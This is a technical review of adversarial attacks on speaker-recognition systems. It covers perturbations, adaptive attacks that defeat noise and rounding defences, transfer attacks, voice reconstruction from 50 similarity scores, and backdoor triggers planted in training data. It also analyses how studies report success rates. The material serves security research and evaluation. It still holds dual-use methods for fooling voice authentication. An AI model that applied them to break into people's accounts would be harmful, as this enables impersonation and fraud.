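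One-step training seems to have made the model worse even against one-step attacks, but most of that difference comes from its lower clean accuracy. Under attack, it kept 24% of its correct answers on clean speech, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. Training on recordings with added random noise didn't help either, as accuracy against the one-step attack fell from 25% to 17%. Training with random noise evidently doesn't teach a network to ignore noise designed to fool it.

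The last column is hard to interpret by itself. An attack without a size limit can usually succeed by adding enough noise, so a defence may have worked even when accuracy is near zero. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, on the same 251 speakers and a similar network, they also reported the noise. Adversarial training left accuracy against the unlimited attack at 0%, but the attack's SNR fell from 55.9 to 37.0 dB, which means the perturbation was nearly nine times as large in amplitude relative to the speech.

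Their results otherwise agree fairly well with the 2020 results. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.7% and raised accuracy against a 100-step attack from zero to 53.8%. A network of about the same size as Jati and colleagues' had a clean error below 1%, which suggests that their 6% error came from the training run.

### Defences the attacker doesn't know about

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and process the recording first, hoping to disturb the perturbation more than the voice. Chen and colleagues tested 22 such transformations on the ten-speaker i-vector system, first against attacks computed without knowledge of the defence.

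| Transformation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Add random noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| Round samples to coarser values | 86.8% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 83.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| MP3, fixed bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

Adding noise looks like an excellent defence here. It lowers clean accuracy by about ten points and restores most of the accuracy lost to the attack. Oddly, it worked slightly better against the hundred-step attack than the ten-step one, although the longer attack had produced a larger confidence margin on the undefended model. Confidence on the original model evidently doesn't predict very well whether an attack will survive a transformation.

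### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows that the defender adds random noise can, at each step, add many different random noises to the recording, compute a gradient for each, and follow the average. The resulting perturbation works for most of the noises the defender might add. Security researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

Rounding needs another trick, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker rounds the recording before running the model on it, but computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. This approximation is crude, but the gradient still points in roughly the right direction because the rounded waveform stays close to the original.

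Chen and colleagues used these methods to weaken both defences and found that most of the 22 transformations became ineffective. Fixed-rate compression was an exception. The trick used for rounding did not improve attacks on it within the usual size limit, and attacks without that limit needed 18 to 20 dB more noise against fixed-rate MP3 and AAC (another audio format) than against the undefended system. Attacks on variable-rate MP3 and AAC succeeded with little extra noise.

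The experiment shows that one approximation failed, which is not enough to conclude that fixed-rate compression is secure. Chen and colleagues traced the failure to the approximation, since fixed-rate compression changes the waveform much more and its output no longer lines up in time with its input. An attacker could realign the two signals or train a network to imitate the compressor. Chen and colleagues suggest trying better approximations but leave this for later work.

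Their own proposal compresses the spectral features instead of the sound. It groups similar slices of the recording and replaces each group with its average, starting from randomly chosen slices so that the grouping varies. They built this into the 251-speaker network and combined it with adversarial training. The combination was 97.8% accurate on clean recordings. Against an adaptive 100-step attack, it was 85.5% accurate, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone.

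They then tuned the attack by raising the number of random groupings averaged at each step from 50 to 275 and cutting the step size to a quarter of its previous value, keeping the limit at 0.002. The new defence's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Accuracy with adversarial training alone fell to 47.0% under a similarly tuned attack, so the new defence's lead shrank from 32 points to 14. The tuned tests used 1,000 of the 2,887 recordings, which gives a sampling error of about three points, far too small to explain the new defence's drop in accuracy.

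With the defence in place, the attack needs 27,500 gradient computations per recording instead of 100, which helps against an attacker who is short of time. But the 85.5% figure already came from a sensible adaptive attack by people who knew exactly how the defence worked, and it still overstated robustness by 25 points. A robustness figure from a single attack setting deserves a lot of suspicion, particularly when the inventors of the defence chose the setting.

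Combining defences can also lower accuracy under attack. A model that used both adversarial training and averaging of neighbouring samples was 43.1% accurate against the 100-step attack, about ten points lower than with adversarial training alone.

### Attacks prepared on another model

Attackers who lack the victim's parameters can use Kenansville, one of the attacks in the defence study, which needs only the system's decisions and changes the recording by signal processing. It reduced the 251-speaker network's accuracy to 0.03%, and adversarial training made no difference. But its perturbations were very audible, with an SNR of 8.7 dB and a PESQ of 1.87 on the ten-speaker set.

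Jati and colleagues instead tested transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on a surrogate model without access to the model under attack. They used their small network and a larger one of the x-vector type, each as the surrogate for the other. Perturbations from the larger network reduced the small one's accuracy from 98% to 8%, while those from the small network reduced the larger one's accuracy from 87% to 36%.

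The results in *AS2T* are much less alarming. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on each of 14 models and tried them on the other 13, apparently with the same ten LibriSpeech speakers. Across all 182 pairs, the victim's accuracy fell by an average of 12.8 points. It fell by 91.8 points when the attackers had the victim's own parameters. Even the lower figure overstates the attack's success, because for each pair they reported the best result from up to 30 attack lengths, and a real attacker couldn't tell in advance which length would work.

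| Test | Goal | Victim's own parameters | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, 251 speakers | Any wrong speaker | 100% | 92% |
| *AS2T*, average over models | Any wrong speaker | 92 points | 13 points |
| *AS2T*, average over models | Chosen speaker | 91 points | 2 points |
| Ordinary iterated attack, ECAPA-TDNN as surrogate | Chosen speaker | 100% | 8% and 1% |
| Spectrum transformation, ECAPA-TDNN as surrogate | Chosen speaker | 99% | 28% and 18% |

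The *AS2T* rows show the change from clean speech. The victim in the first row is the small network. The last two rows come from *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* and cover two victims.

The 2020 result and *AS2T* probably differ because the 2020 models had more in common. Jati and colleagues trained their two networks on the same recordings of the same 251 speakers, while the 14 models in *AS2T* came from five training collections and took four kinds of input. Within *AS2T*, perturbations transferred better between related models. Those made on one x-vector model caused a 58.6-point drop in another, and those made within a family of spectrogram-based networks caused drops of 9 to 49 points. A "black-box" attacker who knows the victim's design and training data is in a much stronger position than one who knows neither.

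Some of the transfer is probably just damage from noise. HuBERT, a large network that takes the raw waveform as input, lost an average of 25 points whichever other model the attacker had used. Yet the share of its outputs that matched the attacker's chosen speaker rose by only 0.1 points. If HuBERT had shared weaknesses with the other models, targeted attacks should have succeeded more often. Neither transfer experiment includes random noise of the same size, which would separate noise damage from shared weaknesses.

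Transfer can also work in one direction only. Perturbations from SincNet cost GE2E, a recurrent network, 36.6 points, while those from GE2E cost SincNet 4.3. Chen and colleagues explain this with a bound. To a first approximation, a perturbation within the limit can change the victim's loss by at most

ε‖∇L_victim‖₁,

the limit times the sum of the absolute slopes. A model with a small sum is hard to move, however similar the surrogate is. SincNet's was 0.007 and GE2E's 0.026. The bound can't be the whole explanation, because ECAPA-TDNN had a sum of 0.173 and most of the surrogates still barely affected it.

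The small slope also suggests a different view of SincNet, the model attacked in the 2020 generator papers. Here it had been trained on TIMIT and identified ten LibriSpeech speakers by their embeddings. Even with full access to the model, the attacks produced the chosen speaker in only about 34% of recordings, the lowest white-box result among the 14 models. The generators did far better partly because they had no hard limit of 0.002 and targeted SincNet's own list of training speakers. Their success rates therefore don't show that SincNet is unusually fragile.

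### Making perturbations transfer

A perturbation may fail to transfer because it exploits details specific to the surrogate. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* tries to prevent this by varying the recording during the attack. Before each gradient computation, the method adds random noise, splits the sound into short slices and frequency bands, multiplies each part by a random factor between 0.25 and 1.75, and converts the result back to a waveform. It averages 20 of these gradients to favour changes that work on all the variants, as an adaptive attacker does against a random defence.

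On the ten-speaker set, targeted success against one victim rose from 8.2% with the ordinary iterated attack to 27.7%, and against another from 1.4% to 17.8%. In open-set identification, the corresponding rates were 19.0% and 15.8%. All the attacks had the same average SNR, so extra noise doesn't explain the improvement. Success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 98.9%, as one would expect if the perturbation relied less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

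The results for a fourth model, RawNet3, look like the result of a fault. In closed-set identification, it made errors on 90.0% of recordings under nearly every attack, including the single-step one, and identified the speaker as the target in about 10%. With ten speakers, a model that assigned every recording to the same speaker would get the same scores. RawNet3 made no errors on clean speech, so something about the attacked files may have caused it to fail. Whatever the cause, the 90% error rate doesn't show which attack is better.

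The study's headline success rate of 70.5% comes from verification on VoxCeleb, for attacks on RawNet3 that used two surrogates. It combines equal numbers of attempts to get strangers accepted and attempts to get genuine speakers rejected. The false acceptance rate, which is the relevant figure for getting into another person's account, was 56.0%. This implies that about 85% of the attempts to get genuine speakers rejected worked.

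### Newer work on LibriSpeech

Researchers have continued to use LibriSpeech for attacks of this kind. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, took 116 speakers with an average of 113 recordings each. Their aim was to protect people's voices from misuse, so they wanted genuine speakers to go unrecognized. The method changes only the parts of the spectrum within 20 dB of a peak level, where loud speech helps to hide the noise. (The paper's conclusion mentions low-energy regions, but the formulas mask those out.)

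The iterated version clearly improved sound quality, with a PESQ of about 3.77, compared with 2.61 for the one-step attack and about 3.3 for an ordinary iterated one. Its effect on recognition is harder to judge. Six attacks on three models all raised the equal error rate to between 40% and 44%, and on ECAPA-TDNN the new iterated method did slightly worse than a single ordinary step. Extra steps made a huge difference to white-box attacks in the other studies, so such uniform results suggest that something in the set-up, perhaps the size limit, capped all six. Park and Kim mention a 20% higher attack success rate in their introduction but report no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the attack would defeat a system with a fixed threshold.

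Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, used LibriSpeech to test a detector that adds a small random change to the input and measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change. Attacked inputs tend to lie close to the boundary between two answers, so these outputs should change more than they do for clean inputs, and a classifier learns to separate the two. The detector seems well suited to attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes. Attacks that continue past that point may be harder to catch, since a hundred steps of PGD gave the wrong speaker a lead of 67 points in Chen and colleagues' test. An attacker who knew about the detector could also include its response in the attack's loss.

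### What a test with ten speakers can show

Ten speakers are enough to show that a model is vulnerable to an attacker with full access. When five small steps can make the model misidentify almost any recording as any of the other nine speakers, enrolling more speakers is unlikely to make it secure. Chen and colleagues repeated the *AS2T* attacks with 100 enrolled speakers and reached the same conclusions about which losses and tasks favour the attacker.

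Transfer rates are harder to interpret, because with only nine wrong speakers to choose from, a random error often hits the target. The average surrogate attack in *AS2T* lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. Spread evenly over the nine other speakers, those errors would have given the target 1.4 points. The targeted attacks gained 2.4 points, so most of their apparent success could be luck. On a list of 251 speakers, random errors would contribute almost nothing, and a gain of 2.4 points would be good evidence that the attacker's choice of target had transferred.

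With five men and five women, five of the nine possible targets for any recording are of the other sex, and those are probably harder to reach with a weak attack. Even with full access, a two-step attack reached the least similar target in 75.2% of recordings and a random target in 81.9%. A larger set of speakers would contain closer matches for almost everyone, and an attacker who could choose the victim would pick one of those.

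Ten speakers is a realistic number for a shared home device that has to tell family members apart. The tests are roughly suited to such a device, as long as the attacker can send audio files to it directly. When a bank checks one claimed identity at a time, the number of other customers hardly matters, and the result depends on the threshold and on how the target's voice compares with the attacker's starting recording. Testing that case requires more pairs of speakers than ten people can supply.

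## Attacks with synthetic speech or tampered training data

Instead of disturbing a genuine recording, an attacker can generate speech that can pass as the victim's. An attacker with access to the training data can also plant a trigger, a signal that later makes the model name a chosen speaker. Researchers report an attack success rate for both methods, but the two rates measure different things.

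Most synthetic-speech experiments use recordings from outside TIMIT and LibriSpeech. None of those described below attacked voices from either corpus, although *FreeTalk* (2025), a defence against speech synthesis attacks, used LibriSpeech alongside VoxCeleb1. Researchers studying backdoor attacks have used both TIMIT and LibriSpeech.

### Two early experiments with generated speech

Cai, Doshi and Valle (2018), in *Attacking Speaker Recognition with Deep Generative Models*, trained a classifier on 102 speakers: 100 from a 2004 collection of telephone conversations, one from VCTK (read English) and one from an audiobook corpus. The classifier also had an "other" class, trained on environmental sounds. It never matched speech generated by WaveNet or SampleRNN to the intended speaker.

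Cai and colleagues' own generator, a generative adversarial network, did much better. In such a network, one network produces samples while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Cai and colleagues also trained the second network to reject real speech by anyone but the target. For one target, this cut the error from 38% to 12%, so the classifier named the target for 88% of the samples. The classifier's accuracy on real speech was about 85%.

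The generator produced spectrograms, which the researchers fed straight into the classifier, so the 88% doesn't describe an attack on a working system. The comparison also favours the new generator, because WaveNet and SampleRNN had to produce sound.

Yuan and Duan (2019), in *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, generated speech audio and tested it against speaker verification. They trained their generator on all 108 usable VCTK speakers, with about half an hour of speech each, so the training data included every speaker it imitated. Their "spoof rate" is the share of synthetic sentences that the verification system accepts as the claimed speaker, with the threshold set at the equal error rate for real speech.

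The average spoof rate was 54.7% against an i-vector system and 68.3% against the GE2E network. GE2E was also much less accurate on ordinary speech, with an equal error rate of 18.7% compared with 1.75% for the i-vector system, so it would have accepted nearly one in five ordinary impostor recordings. The i-vector system accepted synthetic speech about 31 times as often as ordinary impostor recordings, while GE2E accepted it less than four times as often.

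Yuan and Duan also moved the threshold. In one i-vector test, the system accepted 57% of synthetic sentences while rejecting 1.5% of genuine ones. Lowering the spoof rate below 10% meant rejecting about 15% of genuine sentences, which they consider unacceptable in practice. A separate detector of synthetic speech would have protected the system here while rejecting fewer genuine sentences, since one trained on ASVspoof 2019 data distinguished their synthetic sentences from real speech with an equal error rate of 0.47%.

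### Finding a voice from 50 scores

Those attackers had recordings of the victim. In their March 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues assume an attacker who has none and sees only the similarity scores that a verification system returns.

Suppose the attacker wants to get into Ben's account. The attacker has a speaker model of their own and 50 recordings of other people, chosen so that their embeddings point in very different directions. The attacker submits each recording under Ben's name and notes the score. Two good speaker models tend to give similar scores, so each score says roughly how close Ben's voice would be to that recording in the attacker's own model:

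sᵢ ≈ aᵢ · x, for i = 1 to 50.

Here sᵢ is the score, aᵢ is the known embedding of recording i, and x is Ben's unknown embedding. The attacker solves these equations by least squares and passes the result to a generator that turns embeddings into speech.

The 50 equations leave most of x undetermined, because an embedding in this model has 512 numbers. The solution contains only the part of Ben's embedding that lies in the 50 directions tested. If embeddings spread evenly over all directions, the solution's cosine similarity with the full embedding should be about √(50/512), or 0.31. Hwang and colleagues measured values between 0.30 and 0.32.

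That is a poor likeness, about 72 degrees away from Ben's true embedding, but the thresholds are low too. The easiest of the five victim models to fool accepts a similarity of 0.34. The generator probably brings the speech close enough to pass, because it was trained on embeddings of real voices and tends to turn an unrealistic embedding into a realistic voice nearby. When Hwang and colleagues rotated embeddings by 40 degrees, the similarity of the resulting speech to the original voice fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. They didn't report the same test at 72 degrees, and they say they have no complete theory of the effect.

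The generator is a fine-tuned version of YourTTS, a public text-to-speech model. Training always used a fixed sentence, so the model only had to learn voices. One part of the loss makes the generated speech match the embedding it came from:

L₁ = average of [1 − sim(F(v), F(v′))],

where v is a real recording, v′ is the version regenerated from its embedding, and F is the attacker's speaker model. A second part keeps the similarities between different speakers the same before and after generation. With the original YourTTS, the attack on the easiest victim had a success rate of 16.0%. The first loss raised it to 71.4% and both together to 91.7%. Another public generator, SV2TTS, managed 1.57%, which is about what ordinary impostors would get.

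### What the threshold does to 91.65%

Hwang and colleagues tested their attack on the VoxCeleb1 test set, which has 4,708 recordings by 40 people. They didn't use TIMIT, and LibriSpeech appears only in the training data of one victim model, TitaNet-L. Each recording served in turn as the enrolled voice, so the 91.65% success rate means about 4,315 accepted clips. Because each person contributed an average of 118 recordings, a few voices that are easy or difficult to spoof could shift the rate noticeably.

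They tested two thresholds for each model. The thresholds below are cosine similarities, converted from the distances in the paper.

| Victim model | Equal error rate | Looser threshold | Success | Stricter threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet, small | 1.54% | 0.34 | 91.65% | 0.45 | 59.83% |
| ReDimNet, medium | 1.31% | 0.34 | 85.47% | 0.46 | 44.33% |
| SimAM-ResNet34 | 1.16% | 0.37 | 76.23% | 0.49 | 34.54% |
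| SimAM-ResNet100 | 0.76% | 0.39 | 62.23% | 0.51 | 19.86% |
| TitaNet-L | 0.82% | 0.33 | 68.46% | 0.48 | 17.03% |

At the looser threshold, which is the equal-error setting, the five models rank in the same order by attack success as by equal error rate, so the more accurate models were harder to spoof. Five models, four of them trained on the same collection, are too few to show that this holds generally.

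The stricter threshold minimizes a weighted cost,

0.01 × false rejection rate + 0.99 × false acceptance rate,

which suits a system where letting in an impostor is much worse than turning away a customer. (The paper's printed formula swaps the weights, but that would produce a looser threshold.) Average success across the five models drops from 76.8% to 35.1%.

Even so, the attack's 59.83% success rate at the stricter threshold is arguably more alarming for the small ReDimNet. The model's reported minimum cost is 0.1415, apparently after the usual division by 0.01, so its false acceptance rate at that threshold is at most 0.1415/99, or 0.14%. The attack therefore succeeded at least 400 times as often as an ordinary impostor would, compared with about 60 times as often at the looser threshold.

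A threshold can also make an attack look harmless by being so strict that the system rejects most genuine speakers. Hwang and colleagues attacked a model trained on Chinese speech, still using English voices. At a similarity threshold of 0.42, the attack succeeded 60.24% of the time. At 0.65, it succeeded 0.06% of the time (about three recordings), but the system also rejected 60.26% of genuine English speakers, too many for a usable service. Hwang and colleagues point out that a real operator would choose the threshold using Chinese speech.

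An attacker who has recordings of the target can defeat a much stricter threshold. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers from the AISHELL-3 corpus, using 20 minutes of speech from each. They set the threshold to accept one impostor recording in 10,000. Between 43.1% and 82.7% of the cloned speech passed, depending on the cloning software. They tested an ECAPA-TDNN verification model that they had trained themselves on VoxCeleb, although their abstract mentions commercial systems.

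### More queries, and a direct comparison with FAKEBOB

Hwang and colleagues' second attack uses the scores it receives to keep adjusting the embedding. It succeeded for all 100 targets against all five models, averaging about 300 queries at the looser threshold and 800 at the stricter one. With 100 targets, the true failure rate could still be around 3%.

Searching the waveform directly also succeeded every time, but took an average of 6,300 and 13,600 queries. The search started from random noise and put no limit on how the result could sound, so audio accepted as Ben may not sound like Ben, or even like speech. Hwang and colleagues report no listening test for any of their attacks.

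FAKEBOB, run against the same models at the looser threshold, succeeded in 181 of 250 trials, using between 11,500 and 14,300 queries on average depending on the model. The 50-query attack succeeded in 199 with the same victims and threshold. The tasks differed, however, because FAKEBOB had to start from an existing recording and change each sample by at most 0.002. The comparison shows that an attacker who doesn't care what the audio sounds like can need far fewer queries with generated speech.

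Fifty queries may still be too many for a service that locks an account after a few failures. The attack also needs the numerical scores. A detector might help defend against it, although the one Hwang and colleagues tried flagged only 12.6% of their generated speech, compared with 55.9% of speech from the original YourTTS and 8.1% of genuine recordings.

### Planting a trigger in the training data

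Backdoor attackers begin before the model is trained. In the identification studies below, they add a trigger to some training recordings and relabel them with the target's name. The victim then trains the model as usual.

The model also has to keep working normally, so researchers report both the success rate on triggered recordings, usually excluding the target's own speech, and the clean accuracy on ordinary recordings. A model that identified every recording as the target would have a perfect success rate, but with 251 speakers its clean accuracy would be about 0.4%, and its owner would not deploy it.

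*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, from August 2025, uses clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers. Each 220-millisecond click comes at a random point and is about as loud as the speech. The experiments used VoxCeleb2, with 5,994 speakers, and an ECAPA-TDNN model.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, did use LibriSpeech, along with VoxCeleb1, taking 251 speakers from each. Their attack adds no sound. It passes the recording ten times through a filter that delays some frequencies more than others without changing their strength. At their settings, the filter's formula simplifies to

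A(z) = (0.81 + z⁻²) / (1 + 0.81z⁻²),

where z⁻² stands for a delay of two samples. Ten passes delay sound at 4,000 Hz by about 12 milliseconds and the lowest frequencies by about 0.1 milliseconds. A speech recognizer made nearly the same number of errors on the filtered speech, 6.73% of words compared with 6.48%.

| Attack and test | Poisoned share of training data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Success |
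|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 5% | 98.35% → 98.89% | 99.70% |
| Filter, LibriSpeech, x-vector | 5% | 99.60% → 99.56% | 98.71% |
| Filter, LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 5% | 99.09% → 99.33% | 94.89% |
| Filter, VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 5% | 75.09% → 74.24% | 94.66% |
| Filter, VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 5% | 76.73% → 78.27% | 97.82% |
| Filter, VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 5% | 80.42% → 81.36% | 96.24% |
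| Clicks, VoxCeleb2, one target | 0.85% | 92.17% → 92.14% | 97.49% |
| Clicks, VoxCeleb2, 50 targets | 16.63% | 92.17% → 91.11% | 68.92% on average |

On VoxCeleb1, the models recognized the trigger far more reliably than they recognized speakers. They had learned to respond to this particular trigger rather than to filtered sound in general. When Xiong and colleagues changed the filter from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz at test time, the attack's success rate on LibriSpeech fell from 98.7% to 0.9%.

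The click study's headline success rate of 95.04% is for the best of 50 targets in one experiment; the rate for the worst was 54.34%. In another experiment, 20 targets shared the same click. The model identified the speaker as the intended target 5.08% of the time, almost exactly one in 20, and as one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. Counting any of the 20 as a success would have raised the success rate to 99.8%.

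Even when the poisoned share of the training data is small, anyone who counted recordings by speaker would notice it. If the 251 LibriSpeech speakers contribute equally, each supplies 0.4% of the training recordings. Relabelling 5% of the data as one person then means that about 93% of the recordings under that person's name belong to other people. The single-click attack added 1,062 poisoned segments, while speakers had an average of about 21 genuine segments each.

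### When the second number is missing

An attack's success rate can stay high for reasons that have little to do with the trigger. Xiong and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor by removing all sound above 3,400 Hz. On LibriSpeech, the ECAPA-TDNN model's clean accuracy fell to 13.59%, but the attack's success rate was 98.92%. The trigger may have survived, since the filter also delays frequencies below the cut-off. But the model got 86% of ordinary recordings wrong, and it might have assigned many of them to the target even without the trigger. Testing filtered speech without the trigger would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that test.

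The result for RawNet3 is clearer. With the same sound removed, the model's clean accuracy was 94.13% and the attack's success rate was 98.21%. At most 6% of the untriggered recordings can have been classified as the target, so the trigger must cause nearly all of the attack's successes.

Tests of speaker verification need a different second measure alongside the attack success rate, usually the equal error rate on clean speech. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) tested backdoor attacks on TIMIT and VoxCeleb in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*. An older method that uses one trigger for all speakers had a 99.5% success rate against one VoxCeleb model, but it raised the equal error rate from 12.0% to 21.1% because a shared trigger works against training, which is meant to push different speakers' embeddings apart.

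Zhai and colleagues sorted the training speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and poisoned 15% of the data with faint tones, using a different tone for each group. The attacker plays all 20 tones to the system and succeeds if the system accepts any of them. On TIMIT, this worked for 63.5% of enrolments with one model and 47.3% with another, while the equal error rates rose by about one percentage point, to 5.3% and 4.0%. The success rates are consistent with 200 and 149 successes in 315 enrolments (63 test speakers enrolled five times each).

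Twenty tries make 63.5% much less impressive. If 5% of ordinary impostor recordings pass and the attempts are independent, at least one of twenty will pass with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

In practice, impostors' successes would cluster on the victims who are easiest to imitate, so the real figure would be lower. The unpoisoned model accepted the tones for only 2.5% of enrolments, so the poisoning clearly had an effect. But an attacker allowed twenty tries might do nearly as well with recordings of twenty different people and no access to the training data.

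Later backdoor attacks tested on TIMIT have higher reported success rates. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) reports a success rate of 92.0%, with an equal error rate of 4.5%. *MASTERKEY* (2023), which also poisoned 15% of its TIMIT-derived data, reports 100% success against four of five models, with equal error rates of around 6%.

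Verification is harder to attack with a trigger because the person to impersonate usually isn't in the training data. The researchers in the click study had to use a training speaker who sounded like the victim as a stand-in. With 20 stand-ins fixed in advance, success rates were mostly below 20%. When the researchers searched 1,211 enrolled people and 5,994 training speakers for the 20 most similar pairs, several attacks had success rates above 90%, though some still failed. Most enrolled people did not have a training speaker who sounded that similar to them.

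### What counts as an attempt and a success

The percentages in these studies can't be ranked against those for perturbations. The 97.0% that Li and colleagues' universal perturbation reached on TIMIT is below what random guessing would give, while Hwang and colleagues' 59.83% is far above the rate for ordinary impostors. The attackers also have different kinds of access, such as to the model's parameters, its scores or a share of its training data. Kamel and colleagues, who surveyed 86 studies, likewise note that the figures they compiled come from different datasets, models and metrics, and that they didn't re-test the attacks under one protocol.

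| Design | One attempt | Success | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted perturbation, SincNet | One altered test sentence | The model names any wrong speaker | The model's parameters while preparing the attack |
| Targeted perturbation, SincNet | One altered test sentence | The model names the chosen speaker | The same |
| Generated spectrograms, Cai and colleagues | One spectrogram, fed in directly | The classifier names the target | Recordings of the target |
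| Text-to-speech, Yuan and Duan | One synthetic sentence | The system accepts it at the equal-error threshold | About half an hour of the victim's speech |
| Speech from scores, Hwang and colleagues | 50 scored queries, then one generated clip | The system accepts the clip at the stated threshold | Scores, but no recording of the victim |
| Verification backdoor, Zhai and colleagues | One enrolment, tried with 20 triggers | Any trigger passes | Access to the training data |
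| Identification backdoor, clicks or Xiong and colleagues' filter | One triggered recording of someone other than the target | The model names the trigger's target | Access to part of the training data |

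## Re-tests on other recordings and checks for hidden cues

An attack's success rate on TIMIT or LibriSpeech may depend partly on the recordings. Both collections contain English read aloud, mostly in quiet places, and a model trained on them could learn to recognize a reader's microphone or book along with the voice. Researchers have measured how telephone lines, rooms and wording affect speaker recognition, but they have rarely repeated the same attack on other recordings.

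### A 2020 generator on VoxCeleb

Yao and colleagues came close to such a repeat in 2022. To compare their own generator with an older attack, they retrained one of the two Li generators against a ResNet speaker model, using celebrity interviews from VoxCeleb. The ResNet classified 65.6% of recordings as the attacker's chosen speaker in closed-set identification and 56.0% in open-set identification. Without an attack, the rates were 0.09% and 0.84%.

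The table sets these results beside those of the universal generator from 2020. The corpus is only one of many differences.

| | TIMIT | LibriSpeech | VoxCeleb, closed-set | VoxCeleb, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | SincNet | SincNet | ResNet | ResNet |
| Speakers on the list | 462 | 2,484 | 1,211 | 5 |
| Recordings per speaker for training the attack | 5 | about 6 | 35 | 10 |
| Speakers in the test | Same as in training | Same as in training | Same as in training | New |
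| Targets | 5 | 5 | 1, apparently | 1, apparently |
| Targeted success | 97.2% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 56.0% |
| Reported SNR | 48.53 dB | 29.94 dB | 38.56 dB | 33.66 dB |

The universal generator may not be the right comparison. Yao and colleagues call the baseline "UAPs", for universal adversarial perturbations, but the paper they cite for it is the journal version of Li and colleagues' work on the adaptive attacker. If they ran the universal generator, its success rate on VoxCeleb was close to its LibriSpeech figure and far below its TIMIT figure. If they ran the adaptive attacker, its success rate on VoxCeleb was only 6.5 points below its 72.1% on TIMIT.

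The SNRs are of little use for comparison, because Yao and colleagues use the standard formula and the two Li papers give other formulas. The VoxCeleb test also had only one target. The universal generator's success varied so much between LibriSpeech targets that choosing a different celebrity might have changed the VoxCeleb result by tens of percentage points.

Comparisons within Yao and colleagues' study are safer because every attack faced the same model. A ten-step gradient attack had a closed-set success rate of 90.2% at an SNR of about 38.5 dB, and their own generator reached 97.3% at 39.1 dB. The VoxCeleb model was therefore easy enough to fool, and the 65.6% is due more to a weaker attack than to a stronger model. Yao and colleagues had good reason to tune their own generator carefully, but they describe no tuning of the older one.

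In the open-set test, Yao and colleagues trained the attacks on 5,994 speakers and tested them on 40 others, so the 56.0% shows, as the 2020 tests did not, that a trained generator can work on voices it has never processed. New voices probably don't explain why the older generator did worse here than in the closed-set test, because the newer one improved slightly, to 98.0%. The threshold is a likelier reason, because both Li generators trained only until the target outscored everyone else, and here the score also had to pass a threshold. If Yao and colleagues kept that training goal, the target may have scored highest on many recordings without passing the threshold.

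### The same sentences over a telephone line

NTIMIT lets researchers test the effect of the recording channel because it keeps TIMIT's speakers and sentences and changes only the channel. The telephone company NYNEX played every TIMIT sentence through an artificial mouth into a telephone handset, sent it over local and long-distance lines, and recorded the result.

Reynolds (1995), in *Automatic Speaker Recognition Using Gaussian Mixture Speaker Models*, ran the same identification test on both versions. His system described each voice as a mixture of 32 typical spectral shapes. For each of the 630 speakers, it had about 24 seconds of training speech and two test sentences of about three seconds each.

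| Test | TIMIT | NTIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct speaker, 168 speakers | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct speaker, 630 speakers | 99.5% | 60.7% |
| Equal error rate in verification | 0.24% | 7.19% |

The first row comes from an earlier test by Reynolds (1994). On all 630 speakers, the telephone line raised errors from about 6 to about 495 out of 1,260. The system had trained on telephone speech before the NTIMIT test, so unfamiliar sound can't explain the extra errors. The line had removed or obscured information about the speaker.

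Lengthening the list of speakers barely affected accuracy on TIMIT but lowered it steadily on NTIMIT, which contains the same speech sent over telephone lines. List length may therefore matter much more when the signal is damaged, as it also is by an adversarial perturbation. This may support Li and colleagues' explanation that the universal generator had lower targeted success on LibriSpeech because the list of speakers was longer. The comparison is loose, because telephone noise isn't designed to make the system identify a particular speaker.

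Noise and the narrower frequency range account for much of the loss. *The effects of telephone transmission degradations on speaker recognition performance* (1995) applied filtering and noise to TIMIT step by step, in amounts measured on NTIMIT. The paper reports that these steps did not reproduce the whole drop, and it also measured distortion from the telephone microphones.

Every NTIMIT recording went through the same handset, so the corpus can't show how a system handles a change of handset, which is a common difficulty. Reynolds also tested 113 people from Switchboard, a collection of real telephone conversations. The system made errors on 10.8% of tests when the call came from a number the speaker had also used in training, and on 47.3% when it didn't. Only 74 tests came from new numbers, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A new number can mean a new room as well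 as a new telephone. Heck and Weintraub (1997), in *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, traced most errors to a change in the type of handset rather than a change of line.

These error rates come from 1990s systems, and a current network would do better. They matter because the success rate of a non-targeted attack includes errors that the channel causes. Against Reynolds' system on NTIMIT, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 39.3%.

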